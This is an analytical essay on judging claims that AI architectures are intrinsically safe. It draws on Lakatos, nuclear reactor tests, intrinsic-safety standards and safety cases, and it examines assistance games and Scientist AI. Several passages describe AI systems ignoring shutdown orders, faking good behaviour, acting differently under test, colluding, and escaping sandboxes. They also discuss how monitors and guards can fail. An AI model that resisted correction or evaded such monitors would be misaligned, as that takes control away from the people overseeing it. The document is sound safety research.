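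AI developers need Worrall's rule more than astronomers do, because they set so many numbers. Suppose the robot's maker adjusts the weight λ on the guardrail costs until the robot has only 20 collisions in 10,000 trips through a test corridor. The low count shows that the maker chose λ well, but it does not support the claim that guardrails make robots safe. An equally good result in a hospital whose data the maker never used would support that claim, even if the hospital had recorded the data years earlier.

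A preregistered plan's date proves that a prediction came before the result. Worrall's rule also lets an old result count as evidence, but only if the developer can show that it played no part in training or tuning. This will often be impossible for a model trained on much of the internet, so a dated prediction is usually better evidence for AI.

### When should they stop?

Lakatos wanted people to treat young research programmes leniently, since they can take decades to produce results. Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's standards have no practical force without a time limit, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may only be pausing before a long advance. But any time limit is open to the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

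Lakatos replied that his rules were for appraising programmes and did not tell scientists what to work on. In his 1973 talk, he said that people can honestly stick to a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as they keep the record public. He put this more strongly in his book, writing that the scores of rival programmes "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

Feyerabend was not satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the position he attacked to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. It finds no worked-out answer in Lakatos's letters and treats the problem as still open. It also describes a case that makes strict enforcement look unwise. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary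 ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next in the same populations, which heredity could not explain. A funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have cut off the environmental programme before it moved ahead.

Feyerabend seems to have been right about scientists choosing what to study. No formula can tell them when to abandon a line of research, and they can reasonably make different choices. But a hospital deciding whether to remove a robot's bumpers can't leave the question open, because removing them means acting as though the safety claim were true.

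Permission to rely on an architecture can therefore have a time limit even though permission to study it does not. Suppose the hospital gives a design safety credit for two years, then withdraws it and requires bumpers because no new evidence has appeared. If the programme later recovers, as Prout's did, the hospital will have paid for some bumpers it did not need, but if it never recovers, the bumpers will have prevented injuries. Feyerabend's question still partly applies, since the maker can always ask for another six months, but the hospital can allow the research to continue for that time while keeping the bumpers on.

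Even a progressive programme does not earn this permission automatically. Lakatos conceded that with enough resourcefulness and some luck, people can defend any theory progressively for a long time, "even if it is false". He also accepted that his method needed a further principle to connect success in making new predictions with truth. So a good record is a reason to run severe tests of a particular safety claim, but it cannot replace them.

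### Programmes that cannot move

Johannes Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, thinks that "progressive" and "degenerating" leave out a third possibility. His main examples come from fundamental physics, where theorists have ideas that no affordable machine can test. He calls a programme stagnant if it meets four conditions:

- its own researchers regard the lack of confirmed predictions as a problem;
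- no rival programme is making progress on the same questions;
- the obstacle lies outside the programme, for example in the limits of current instruments, and does not come from bad theory or bad method;
- the questions are important enough to justify continuing.

Branahl wants "stagnant" to be a neutral label, because nobody can evaluate a programme whose predictions can't be checked. He doesn't claim to have found the missing time limit. He writes that "Feyerabend wins" whatever limit one proposes, although researchers in each field usually have a rough sense of when results are overdue.

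AI architects will be tempted to call their programmes stagnant rather than degenerating. Anyone who says that a design's benefits will appear only in much more capable machines is in effect doing this, and some of them may be right. But the third condition is hard to meet in AI, since researchers can usually build a small version of a design and check in simulation whether the mechanism works at all. The second is hard to meet too, because other approaches to AI safety produce results, good and bad, every month. A programme that really is stagnant deserves patience and perhaps money, but by Branahl's definition nobody can yet tell whether it is any good, so it should receive no safety credit.

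### Assistance games from 2016 to 2025

Assistance games have a long enough history to show how these ideas apply to a proposed safe architecture. The core idea is that a machine will have its own reasons to accept correction if it is uncertain what people want and treats their actions as evidence.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The paper offered this game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's. Earlier methods had the robot watch an expert do a task as well as possible. The paper proved that this is not always the best way to teach, because a good teacher will sometimes do the task less efficiently to make the goal clearer. Simulated robots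 did learn more from demonstrations chosen to teach, which confirmed a new prediction, but the prediction was about learning rather than safety.

The safety claim came a year later, when the same four researchers published *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it does not know. It can act, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, then

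expected value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone, so it never loses by waiting. It gains whenever the person might stop it from making a mistake.

For example, suppose the hospital robot estimates that a delivery has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the staff and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 6 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). Waiting for a nurse who always judges correctly is worth 8, because she allows the good deliveries and stops the bad ones. If she is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 20%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if it expects the nurse to be wrong less often than it would be. A robot that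 is 99% sure will wait only for a nurse it expects to err less than once in 100 decisions.

This is the programme's best testable claim. It predicts how a machine's deference will change as the machine becomes more certain or the people around it become less reliable. The four researchers concluded that giving machines an appropriate amount of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs. They were open about the fact that deference depends on human error. Sometimes people would want that dependence, since a driverless car should not stop on a motorway because a toddler has pressed a button. But deference may also fade as a machine becomes more confident, which is when people might most want to keep the off switch.

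Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), whose title uses the initials of the 2016 paper, challenged a different premise, that the robot's uncertainty covers the true preferences. It covers only those its programmers thought to include. If they left out the true ones, the robot may treat an order to shut down as uninformative and ignore it. Suppose the hospital robot's list of possible preferences includes speed and battery life but not patients' sleep. If a nurse orders it to shut down at night because it is noisy, the robot will take the order for a mistake. Carey constructed scenarios in which such errors remove the robot's incentive to obey.

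Carey's result also added testable content, because it describes a fault that experimenters can deliberately build into a machine. Supporters of assistance games can correctly reply that the theorem holds when the machine's model of people includes the truth. But unless they also offer a way to check the model before it fails, their reply is the kind of revision Lakatos considered poor, because it leads to no new predictions. Carey would prefer systems that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that one small, verified module works.

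*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. Its main finding is that a machine may then avoid the off switch even when the person is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing. A small example shows how this can happen. The robot can see whether a corridor is clear or crowded, and only the nurse knows whether a delivery is urgent. All four combinations are equally likely, and the delivery has these values:

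| | Urgent | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | +10 | +2 |
| Crowded corridor | +4 | −10 |

If the robot always waits, the nurse cannot tell whether the corridor is crowded, so she will allow urgent deliveries and stop routine ones, for an average value of 3.5. The two do better if the robot goes ahead whenever the corridor is clear and waits only when it is crowded, which raises the value to 4. Under this plan, which is the best for both of them, the nurse has no chance to stop the robot when its camera shows a clear corridor, so nobody will catch the mistake if the camera is wrong.

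*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also found that letting the human and the machine exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less. Few people would have guessed this, so it is the kind of risky prediction that Lakatos valued. So far it is a result about ideal players in a game, not an observation of a working machine. The paper concludes that designers may have to give up some of the value a machine produces to strengthen its incentive to defer. It also cites work showing that a machine in an assistance game can have reason to tamper with what people see.

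By 2025 researchers were building larger systems. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues including Russell and Dragan, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they had. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Laidlaw and colleagues took this as a sign that assistance games are a practical way to train assistants in complex settings. Critics had good reason to doubt this, because the calculations had seemed far too hard. The programme made real progress, but the main results were about how much the assistant helped, and did not establish that it would let a player switch it off.

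*The Oversight Game* (2025) models the off switch more closely but departs from the central idea of assistance games. An AI agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to oversee it. The 2017 off-switch game is a special case in which the person always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the agent down. But the agent's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, whereas in an assistance game it comes from uncertainty about what the person wants. If agents trained this way turn out to be safe, that will be good news, but it will not confirm the idea behind assistance games.

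A supporter could fairly compare this history with Newton's. Lakatos describes how Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun, knowing that this was false, and then added a moving sun, more planets and planets with a size. The errors in the early versions were no reason to reject the programme. Assistance games have likewise gone from a perfect, fully informed person to one who makes mistakes and cannot see everything. But Newton's later models explained many of the observed motions of the planets, whereas the more realistic assistance games have mostly revealed new conditions under which a machine stops deferring.

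The programme is doing well as research. It has produced surprising results, and some of the most damaging ones came from its own founders. The case for safety credit is weaker, because none of these steps confirmed a new prediction about deference in a working system. Researchers could test such a prediction with fairly little effort. They could add an off switch to the Minecraft game, vary how often simulated players press it by mistake, and publish in advance the error rate at which the assistant should start to ignore them. If the assistant changed its behavior near that rate, and a similar assistant with a fixed goal did not, the programme's core claim would have passed a test it could easily have failed.

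### A record that outsiders can keep

Lakatos asked for public scores but did not say who should keep them, and researchers are not the best judges of their own field. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, applied Lakatos's test to their own work, which uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain, and found it "highly progressive". They give reasons and may be right, but few researchers would publish the opposite verdict on their own work. They also treat the fact that doctored images fool these networks as a guide to better models. That is sensible in brain science, but in a safety programme an attacker can also exploit the same weakness today, so the record has to list it as a failure however much researchers learn from it.

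A university, an insurer or a regulator could keep the record on a single page. The record for the safety claim in assistance games might look like this, based only on the work described above.

| Entry | What the keeper writes down | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The claim that supporters will not give up | Uncertainty about human preferences gives a machine reason to accept correction |
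| Predictions | Each one, with its date, the result that would count against it and a deadline | 2017: deference rises with the machine's uncertainty and falls with human error. No deadline |
| Failures | Every failure, including those that supporters have explained | 2018: deference can fail if the machine's model of people is wrong. 2024: it can fail if the person sees less than the machine. Both in theory |
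| Revisions | What changed, and what the new version predicts that the old one did not | 2024: limited communication can reduce deference |
| Confirmed new predictions | Only those about the named hazard, from data that nobody used to build the system | None |

The keeper should never delete an entry. If supporters withdraw a prediction, the keeper should record the withdrawal on a new, dated line. If a repair works but does not follow from the core, the keeper should list it under revisions and note that it does not follow, because otherwise a long list of patches can look like a run of successes. When a new version abandons the core, as *The Oversight Game* does, the keeper should open a new page so that the old programme is not credited with the new one's results. The same kind of page would suit Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues revised between 2025 and 2026.

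Supporters may complain that a blank in the last row makes a young programme look worse than it is. The keeper can address this by printing the year the programme began and letting supporters add a comment beside any entry. A funder may see the blank and decide that the idea deserves another five years, but a hospital should keep the bumpers on.

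## What do safety regulators demand, and how strict should AI's standard be?

Regulators in other fields have already faced the hospital's choice about the robot's bumpers. Designers of reactors, and of electrical equipment for mines and refineries, have long asked regulators to credit features they consider safe by nature, so regulators have had to write down what evidence would persuade them.

### The American nuclear rules

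The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. One of its rules applies to any design that uses "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to stay safe, and to any that differs significantly from the water-cooled reactors it licensed before 1997. eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, gives applicants two ways to win approval. They can show all of the following:

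- Analysis, tests, experience or some combination of these demonstrates how each safety feature performs.
- The same kinds of evidence show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable.
- There are enough data to check the analytical tools behind the safety analysis, across normal running, sudden changes and specified accidents.

Or they can test a prototype plant across the same range of conditions. The NRC may then impose extra requirements on the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect the public in case a test goes wrong.

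Calling a feature "inherent" therefore brings a design under this rule and does not exempt it from any requirement. The requirement about interactions matters because parts that work separately can fail when combined. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software that combined their signals kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never determined where she was heading.

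The NRC also has newer licensing rules, called Part 53. Under eCFR's *Design requirements*, designers must consider how features interact throughout the plant and what conditions they will meet over its lifetime, including the effects of ageing and radiation. They must also assign each safety function to some combination of people, automation, active or passive equipment, and inherent characteristics. An AI developer could do the same, considering retraining and software updates instead of ageing.

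Neither rule gives a number for how much evidence is enough. Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" leave that to the NRC's judgment.

### Reactors with the cooling switched off

On 3 April 1986, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory twice cut off the cooling of a working reactor at full power. The reactor, EBR-II, was cooled by liquid sodium and produced 62.5 megawatts of heat. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports that the engineers stopped the pumps that push sodium through the core in one test and blocked the reactor's normal outlet for heat in the other. They had bypassed the automatic shutdown that normally follows a loss of flow.

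The reactor shut itself down both times without damage, mainly because its materials expand as they heat up. More neutrons escape from an expanded core, which slows the chain reaction. When the engineers blocked the outlet for heat, the sodium entering the core warmed by only about 45°C, according to *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant*.

The engineers ran 19 loss-of-flow tests in all, starting in May 1985 at about a sixth of full power. They predicted the temperatures before each test, compared them with the measurements afterwards, and went further only once they understood any differences. They also heated some fuel in the reactor until it failed, to find out how much margin they had. Shortly before the final tests, they recalculated the predictions for the fuel that was actually in the core.

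They kept some protections. A special automatic shutdown was ready in case the core got too hot. They also cut power to the motors that move the control rods, because a rod that moved out by mistake could easily have overpowered the natural feedback. And the pumps had to slow down gradually, over about 95 seconds in one of the full-power tests. If they had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed the special shutdown to stay within its temperature limits. Planchon and colleagues write that the results show such reactors can be "extraordinarily and inherently safe", but the tests support a narrower claim about losses of cooling. The paper leaves accidents with rising power for later experiments.

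China tested a much larger reactor in 2023. The HTR-PM plant in Shandong has two helium-cooled modules that use billiard-ball-sized spheres of coated fuel. Engineers from Tsinghua University ran each module at 200 megawatts of heat, out of a possible 250, then cut the power to its helium blower and feedwater pump and monitored temperatures for 50 hours. Duckett's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* reports a peak of around 900°C, below the fuel's limit of 1,620°C.

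Tsinghua University announced that the HTR-PM tests were the first to confirm that inherently safe reactors exist on a commercial scale. In *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, GRS, a German nuclear safety organization, accepts that this was the first commercial-scale demonstration of a reactor getting rid of its leftover heat without active cooling. But it disagrees with the label "inherently safe reactor" and, in line with the IAEA's old advice, calls the HTR-PM a reactor with inherently safe characteristics.

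GRS's account also shows what the tests left out. Cutting the power triggered the emergency shutdown, which inserted the control rods, so the tests did not show that the reactor can stop its own chain reaction. The helium also stayed in the reactor. Tsinghua's announcement calls them "loss-of-coolant tests", but the scientific paper's title more accurately says "loss-of-cooling". GRS says simple calculations cover an actual loss of helium. Air or water could still get into the core. Water could enter through a leak because the steam side runs at higher pressure, and it would speed up the chain reaction and corrode the graphite. Serious damage from air would probably require two leaks at once.

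Tests at smaller reactors fill some of these gaps. In Japan, JAEA stopped all the gas circulators of its HTTR reactor at full power and blocked the control rods from going in, a harder test than China's. German engineers had earlier simulated a loss of helium at the AVR, a small pebble-bed reactor. *Preparation, conduct, and experimental results of the AVR loss-of-coolant accident simulation test* reports that the core heated up for about 13 hours, then cooled, and stayed within its limits throughout the five-day test.

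No single test covers a large reactor that loses its power, helium and control rods at once. The NRC's rule allows evidence from separate tests to be combined, as long as there are enough data to check the calculations that connect them.

### A label with three levels

The electrical industry uses "intrinsically safe" as a formal label for equipment that works among explosive gases. IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), the current edition of the international standard IEC 60079-11, applies it to equipment whose circuits cannot themselves ignite the surrounding gas. The conditions are narrow: some circuits qualify only on battery power, for instance, and equipment outside the danger zone must also be assessed if the safety of the circuits inside depends on it.

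There are three levels, which NSW Government's *Intrinsic safety Ex i*, from an Australian test laboratory, defines by the faults that assessors apply.

| Level | The circuit must not cause ignition |
|---|---|
| ia | in normal operation, or with two countable faults |
| ib | in normal operation, or with one countable fault |
| ic | in normal operation |

A countable fault is the failure of a part that meets the standard's construction rules. At the top two levels, assessors assume that parts that don't meet the rules may also fail. They don't count those failures towards the one or two countable faults, so a maker who uses such parts faces a harder test.

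Assessors first study the circuit diagrams to find the worst combination of faults. They then build that case and connect it to a machine that makes and breaks the circuit 1,600 times inside an explosive gas. They also check that no component gets hot enough to ignite the gas. The standard adds a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 on current, for example, a circuit that will carry 100 milliamps must not ignite the gas at 150. Before issuing a certificate, the laboratory also requires a quality assessment, because a badly made copy of a good design may be unsafe.

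By the rule of three, 1,600 sparks without an ignition show only that the chance of ignition is below about one in 530 per spark. That limit would be alarming in a mine if it were the only evidence. Engineers can rely on such a short test because they know how ignition depends on voltage, current and stored energy, and they test the worst case with a margin.

### An argument that reviewers try to break

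A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the broader term "assurance case", describe a hierarchy in which evidence supports small claims and small claims support larger ones. For the hospital robot's speed limiter, the top claim might be that the robot never exceeds 5 km/h in this hospital. The smaller claims supporting it would be that the sensor is accurate enough, based on measurements from robots in use; that the program is correct, based on the proof; and that there are no ramps, based on a survey of the floors.

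Reviewers then look for a way to defeat the argument. One might ask what happens if a hurried nurse is pushing the robot, since cutting the motor wouldn't slow it down. The maker has to answer with evidence, change the design or narrow the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no credible new information would overturn it. This is a demanding standard, but reviewers can only test the case against objections they think of.

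They prefer such cases to general codes of practice, which the EU uses for general-purpose AI. They write that other industries moved from codes to cases after bad experiences taught them that assurance has to start from the hazards of a specific system in a specific setting. They would place much of the scrutiny inside AI companies, combined with public disclosure, because outsiders know too little about the products. They acknowledge that this approach, which American aviation partly follows, is vulnerable to capture by the industry, as the scandal over Boeing's MCAS flight-control software showed. Many products may rely on a single architecture, so it seems wise to have outsiders challenge the argument for its safety as well.

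### What transfers to AI

AI developers could already copy much of this. They can name one hazard and introduce faults on purpose, as the electrical standard does. The invented company with the split office assistant introduced a fault when it retrained some copies to obey any instruction they found in a message. It could add a second fault, such as a broken filter on the form that passes between the two models, and report the results separately for no faults, one fault and two faults.

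Developers can also predict a test's numerical results in advance, as the EBR-II engineers did. If a designer expects two leaks in 300 campaigns and sees none, the result is safer than expected but is also slight evidence against the designer's theory. Developers can also test at full scale. If a reactor core doubles in every dimension at the same power density, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to lose it through. A small core can therefore be safe where a large one of the same design would not be. Nobody has an equally reliable formula for how a safety mechanism changes as an AI model grows, so AI developers have even more reason to test the version they plan to release.

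The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can accept a collection of separate tests because well-understood equations connect them, but AI has few such equations. AI's closest equivalent to a safety factor is probably testing a system against attackers who have more time and better access than real ones will have.

AI's hazards are also harder to list. An intrinsically safe circuit has to avoid igniting gas, by spark or by heat. A general-purpose chatbot has different hazards in each setting where people use it, so Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can assure its safety in general. They advise its makers to provide connections through which others can add protections for each use. For AI with human-level ability or beyond, they think even identifying the hazards in advance is impossible.

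Finally, metal expands the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model may recognize a test and act differently, and retraining can change its behavior. This is a reason to give credit more readily to simple, fixed parts of a design than to learned ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby build their main proposal on that difference. They would assume as little as possible about the learned parts and surround them with *guards*, conventional components that check what the AI is about to do and can override it. For example, an ordinary navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area. Sometimes a change of plan makes a guard feasible, such as running a driverless shuttle on rails so that it doesn't need AI to find its way among other traffic.

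A car on an ordinary street is harder to protect, because a guard that uses no AI may detect too little of its surroundings and brake too late or too often. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying nuclear plants, where a control system runs the reactor, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly checked one shuts it down if both fail. In a car, AI could do the first two jobs and a conventional emergency brake the third. The car's safety would then depend on the brake, and the AI systems would be credited only with making its harsh interventions rare. A new architecture could be considered for this limited credit long before it was fit to replace a safeguard.

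### A code for the research behind the claim

A safety case is only as good as the research it cites. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles to make that research easier to check:

- publish plans, code and data;
- report failures and conflicts of interest;
- match the strength of each claim to its evidence;
- have someone independent verify it;
- preserve the materials;
- attack the system and publish the results;
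- keep a register of what remains unknown;
- say which decisions the claim can support.

The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone with an early idea needs only to label guesses as guesses, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Someone who wants to justify a deployment has to follow all eight principles, with exceptions for dangerous information. Navaie also suggests choosing by lottery which important claims get an independent check, so that developers cannot steer checkers away from weak claims.

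In Navaie's pilot of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim, and only one met the standard for openness. Four papers reported worst-case results, all of them about attacks or robustness, while none of the papers on human feedback or the inner workings of models reported any. Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code, and no group earned any marks for keeping a structured account of its uncertainties.

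Navaie acknowledges most of the code's limits. Following it shows only that outsiders can check how researchers reached a claim, not that a system is safe. Navaie did most of the scoring, and nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more reliable. Following the code also takes time and money, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. Navaie proposes, among other remedies, that journals and conferences require the code for major safety claims and that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

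Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence as the possible harm gets worse, which seems right. Navaie does not hold AI to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because AI lacks the data and the well-defined failures needed to calculate such a figure. But a summary table in the same paper is stricter, treating any nonzero chance of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until researchers have exhaustively analyzed and reduced it. Nobody could apply this standard evenly, because the AI systems already in use would fail it too.

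### When one protection can replace another

A developer who wants to drop a safeguard needs to know what it adds to the architecture. If each has to fail before harm occurs, then

chance of harm = chance that the architecture fails × chance that the safeguard also fails when it does.

Suppose the split office assistant leaks in one attack campaign in 1,000, and a monitor scans outgoing email for secrets. If the monitor misses one leak in ten, the overall rate is one in 10,000, and removing the monitor would make leaks ten times as frequent. But the monitor may be weak against the same tricks that defeat the split, perhaps because both rely on the same language model. If it misses nine leaks in ten, removing it would only raise the rate from nine in 10,000 to ten in 10,000.

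Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses of this kind by comparing seven safety methods under seven conditions. The table gives their verdicts on three of the methods. In AI feedback, one model grades another's answers against written principles. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that are associated with traits such as dishonesty.

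| Condition | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay much for safety | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on a narrow task causes wide misbehavior | May fail | May fail | Holds |
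| Checking work is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training for good behavior carries over in dangerous ways | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Another common proposal, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, has the same verdicts as AI feedback, so a developer who uses both has less protection than two methods would suggest. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition threatens both.

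These verdicts rest on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. "May fail" means a non-negligible chance of failure, so two methods with the same verdict won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. They also left out monitors and other outside controls, the safeguards a developer with a new architecture would probably most like to drop.

Developers can measure the overlap directly by breaking the architecture on purpose. The office assistant's makers could let the planner read every message in full, have attackers try to steal secrets, and count how many leaks the monitor catches. Like the EBR-II engineers, they would switch off one protection to see how well another works without it. The attacks should include any known to defeat the intact design as well, because the monitor will have to catch the leaks they cause.

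Most water-cooled reactors sit inside a pressure-tight containment building, but the HTR-PM doesn't have one. Its designers rely instead on the coatings around each fuel particle to hold in the radioactive material, and on filters for the small amounts that escape. GRS accepts this reasoning but writes that the reactor building is then not a real barrier. A regulator who approves this design therefore needs strong evidence about how the fuel behaves in accidents that the 2023 tests did not cover, such as air getting into the core.

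### How sure is sure enough?

The evidence needed to drop a safeguard depends on what the safeguard costs and what it would prevent. Let K be its yearly cost, and D the harm it would prevent each year if the safety claim is false. If the claim is true, assume that the safeguard prevents nothing. With a probability p that the claim is true, keeping the safeguard costs K, and dropping it costs (1 − p) × D on average. Dropping it is therefore cheaper only if

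p > 1 − K/D.

The table shows this for three invented cases. The last column starts from a 10% chance that the claim is true and uses the severe test described earlier, in which each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 19.

| Safeguard | K | D | Confidence needed to drop it | Severe tests to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumpers that prevent a tenth of injuries | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 1 |
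| Bumpers that prevent all injuries | $100,000 | $2 million | 95% | 2 |
| A monitor that stops catastrophic network attacks | $1 million | $1 billion | 99.9% | 4 |

Evidence that is enough for one decision can be far too little for another. As the standard gets stricter, the number of tests needed grows slowly, because each passed test multiplies the odds that the architecture is safe, but only if the tests look for different faults.

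People will disagree about the starting probability. Someone who starts by giving the claim a 1% chance would want three severe tests before removing the better bumpers. A regulator can try a range of starting probabilities. If reasonable ones lead to different decisions, the safeguard should stay until there is more evidence.

There are good reasons to set a stricter standard than the formula does. The developer saves the monitor's $1 million cost by omitting it, while strangers would suffer most of the $1 billion in harm, so the developer shouldn't be the one to decide whether to omit it. A catastrophe is also irreversible, whereas a hospital can refit its bumpers after a bad month.

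There are also reasons to set the standard lower. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, and long, expensive testing adds to it. If the tax gets too high, developers will stay with designs that need no new evidence, or ignore the standard where it is voluntary, and neither would improve safety.

### Does a high bar protect the old designs?

A high bar for new architectures can protect today's less safe ones simply because they came first. The NRC's rule seems open to this objection, since it puts an extra burden on reactors that use inherent or passive means and exempts conventional water-cooled designs from before 1997. But those designs already had decades of operating experience, which counts as evidence under the rule. Today's AI systems have a much shorter record, which includes the agents that broke out of their sandboxes and hacked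 Hugging Face.

The complaint is strong when the question is whether people may use a new design at all. Suppose a hospital's old robots, with bumpers, injure ten people a year. New robots with the same bumpers would injure four if their maker's safety claim is true, and 12 if it is false, because unfamiliar machines bring unfamiliar faults. The expected number of injuries is then

4p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 8p,

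which is below ten whenever p is above 25%. If the hospital thinks the claim has a 60% chance of being true, it should expect about seven injuries a year from the new robots. A regulator who insisted on 95% before allowing them would cause almost three extra injuries a year.

Confidence of 60% isn't enough to justify removing the bumpers. By the earlier calculation, removing bumpers that prevent all injuries requires 95%. A regulator can therefore approve a new design on fairly modest evidence and still demand strong evidence before anyone removes a safeguard because of that design. The comparison also assumes that the new robots make as many deliveries as the old ones. If the hospital trusts the new robots so much that it doubles their deliveries, it should expect about 14 injuries a year instead of ten.

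The burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to rely on a safety feature, old or new. A company that cuts back its monitoring because it has trained a conventional chatbot to behave well should have to show that the training works, just as the maker of a new architecture would. Dung and Mai's verdicts suggest that this would often be difficult, because the cheap methods now in wide use have most of their weaknesses in common.

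If a design's failure would be catastrophic, even 25% may be too low for its first use. The NRC's option of testing a prototype under extra protections is a better model for such designs. A developer could run a new kind of AI agent at full capability on a closed network, with the usual monitors and a human approving each action, and collect the evidence needed to request more freedom for the agent.

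## How does the case for Scientist AI measure up?

Scientist AI is a predictor without goals of its own that Yoshua Bengio and LawZero want to build. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a theorem about it, together with the assumptions the theorem needs and a way to refute one of them. Few proposals for safe architectures give critics as much to examine. LawZero has not yet published results from a working version, so for now the case for crediting Scientist AI with intrinsic safety consists almost entirely of the argument.

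### How the system would work

Developers train today's models to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and then reward them for getting results or pleasing raters. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio hypothesizes that these two steps explain much of the misbehavior of AI agents in 2026. Scientist AI would replace both steps.

The first stage, contextualization, turns raw text into true-or-false statements and labels each one as a fact or as a claim somebody made. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. For example, a flat-Earth web page becomes the statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false. During training, the model also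 has to estimate whether the claim itself is true, since its truth is one possible explanation for why someone made it. This training is meant to teach the model to explain what people write rather than imitate it.

In the second stage, developers train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is in a given context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating on all the data. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, and developers must not choose between versions on that basis either. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action.

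Finally, a guardrail screens each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. Suppose releasing an answer would raise that probability tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A guardrail that allows at most a twofold increase would withhold the answer. LawZero also wants to run this check on actions that other companies' AI agents propose.

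### The claim in five parts

| Part | What Bengio and colleagues state |
|---|---|
| Design | A predictor that starts from random weights, learns only from labeled statements and gets no reward for the effects of its answers, behind a guardrail |
| Hazard | A harm that the designers name and that the predictor could cause only through many coordinated errors |
| Envelope | One predictor, trained on data that nobody selected to cause harm, with no deliberate misuse |
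| Mechanism | Dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, and training has no signal that would single them out |
| Capability | No limit |

The case for Scientist AI is more complete than most published claims. It depends on the training signal, so it no longer holds if a buyer retrains the predictor with rewards for results. The makers of the split office assistant made a broader claim, which was supposed to hold however people trained the models.

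A great advantage of the rule about rewards is that outsiders can check it. Nobody can observe a hidden goal directly, but an auditor can read the training code to see whether results after release affect training. The auditor would also have to watch the company, because a company that retires every predictor its customers dislike is selecting predictors by their effects, even if each training run obeys the rule.

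### Two unknown numbers

Training involves chance, starting with the random initial weights, so the same recipe can produce different predictors. The theorem counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the named harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, a score that is zero for the posterior and positive for everything else. They then prove that

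probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply the share in a band.

Suppose R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 10. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most one in 100,000. If developers trained 1,000 predictors separately, the chance that at least one of them was dangerous would be at most 1%. But if C_bad is a million, the bound on each predictor is 1, which rules out nothing.

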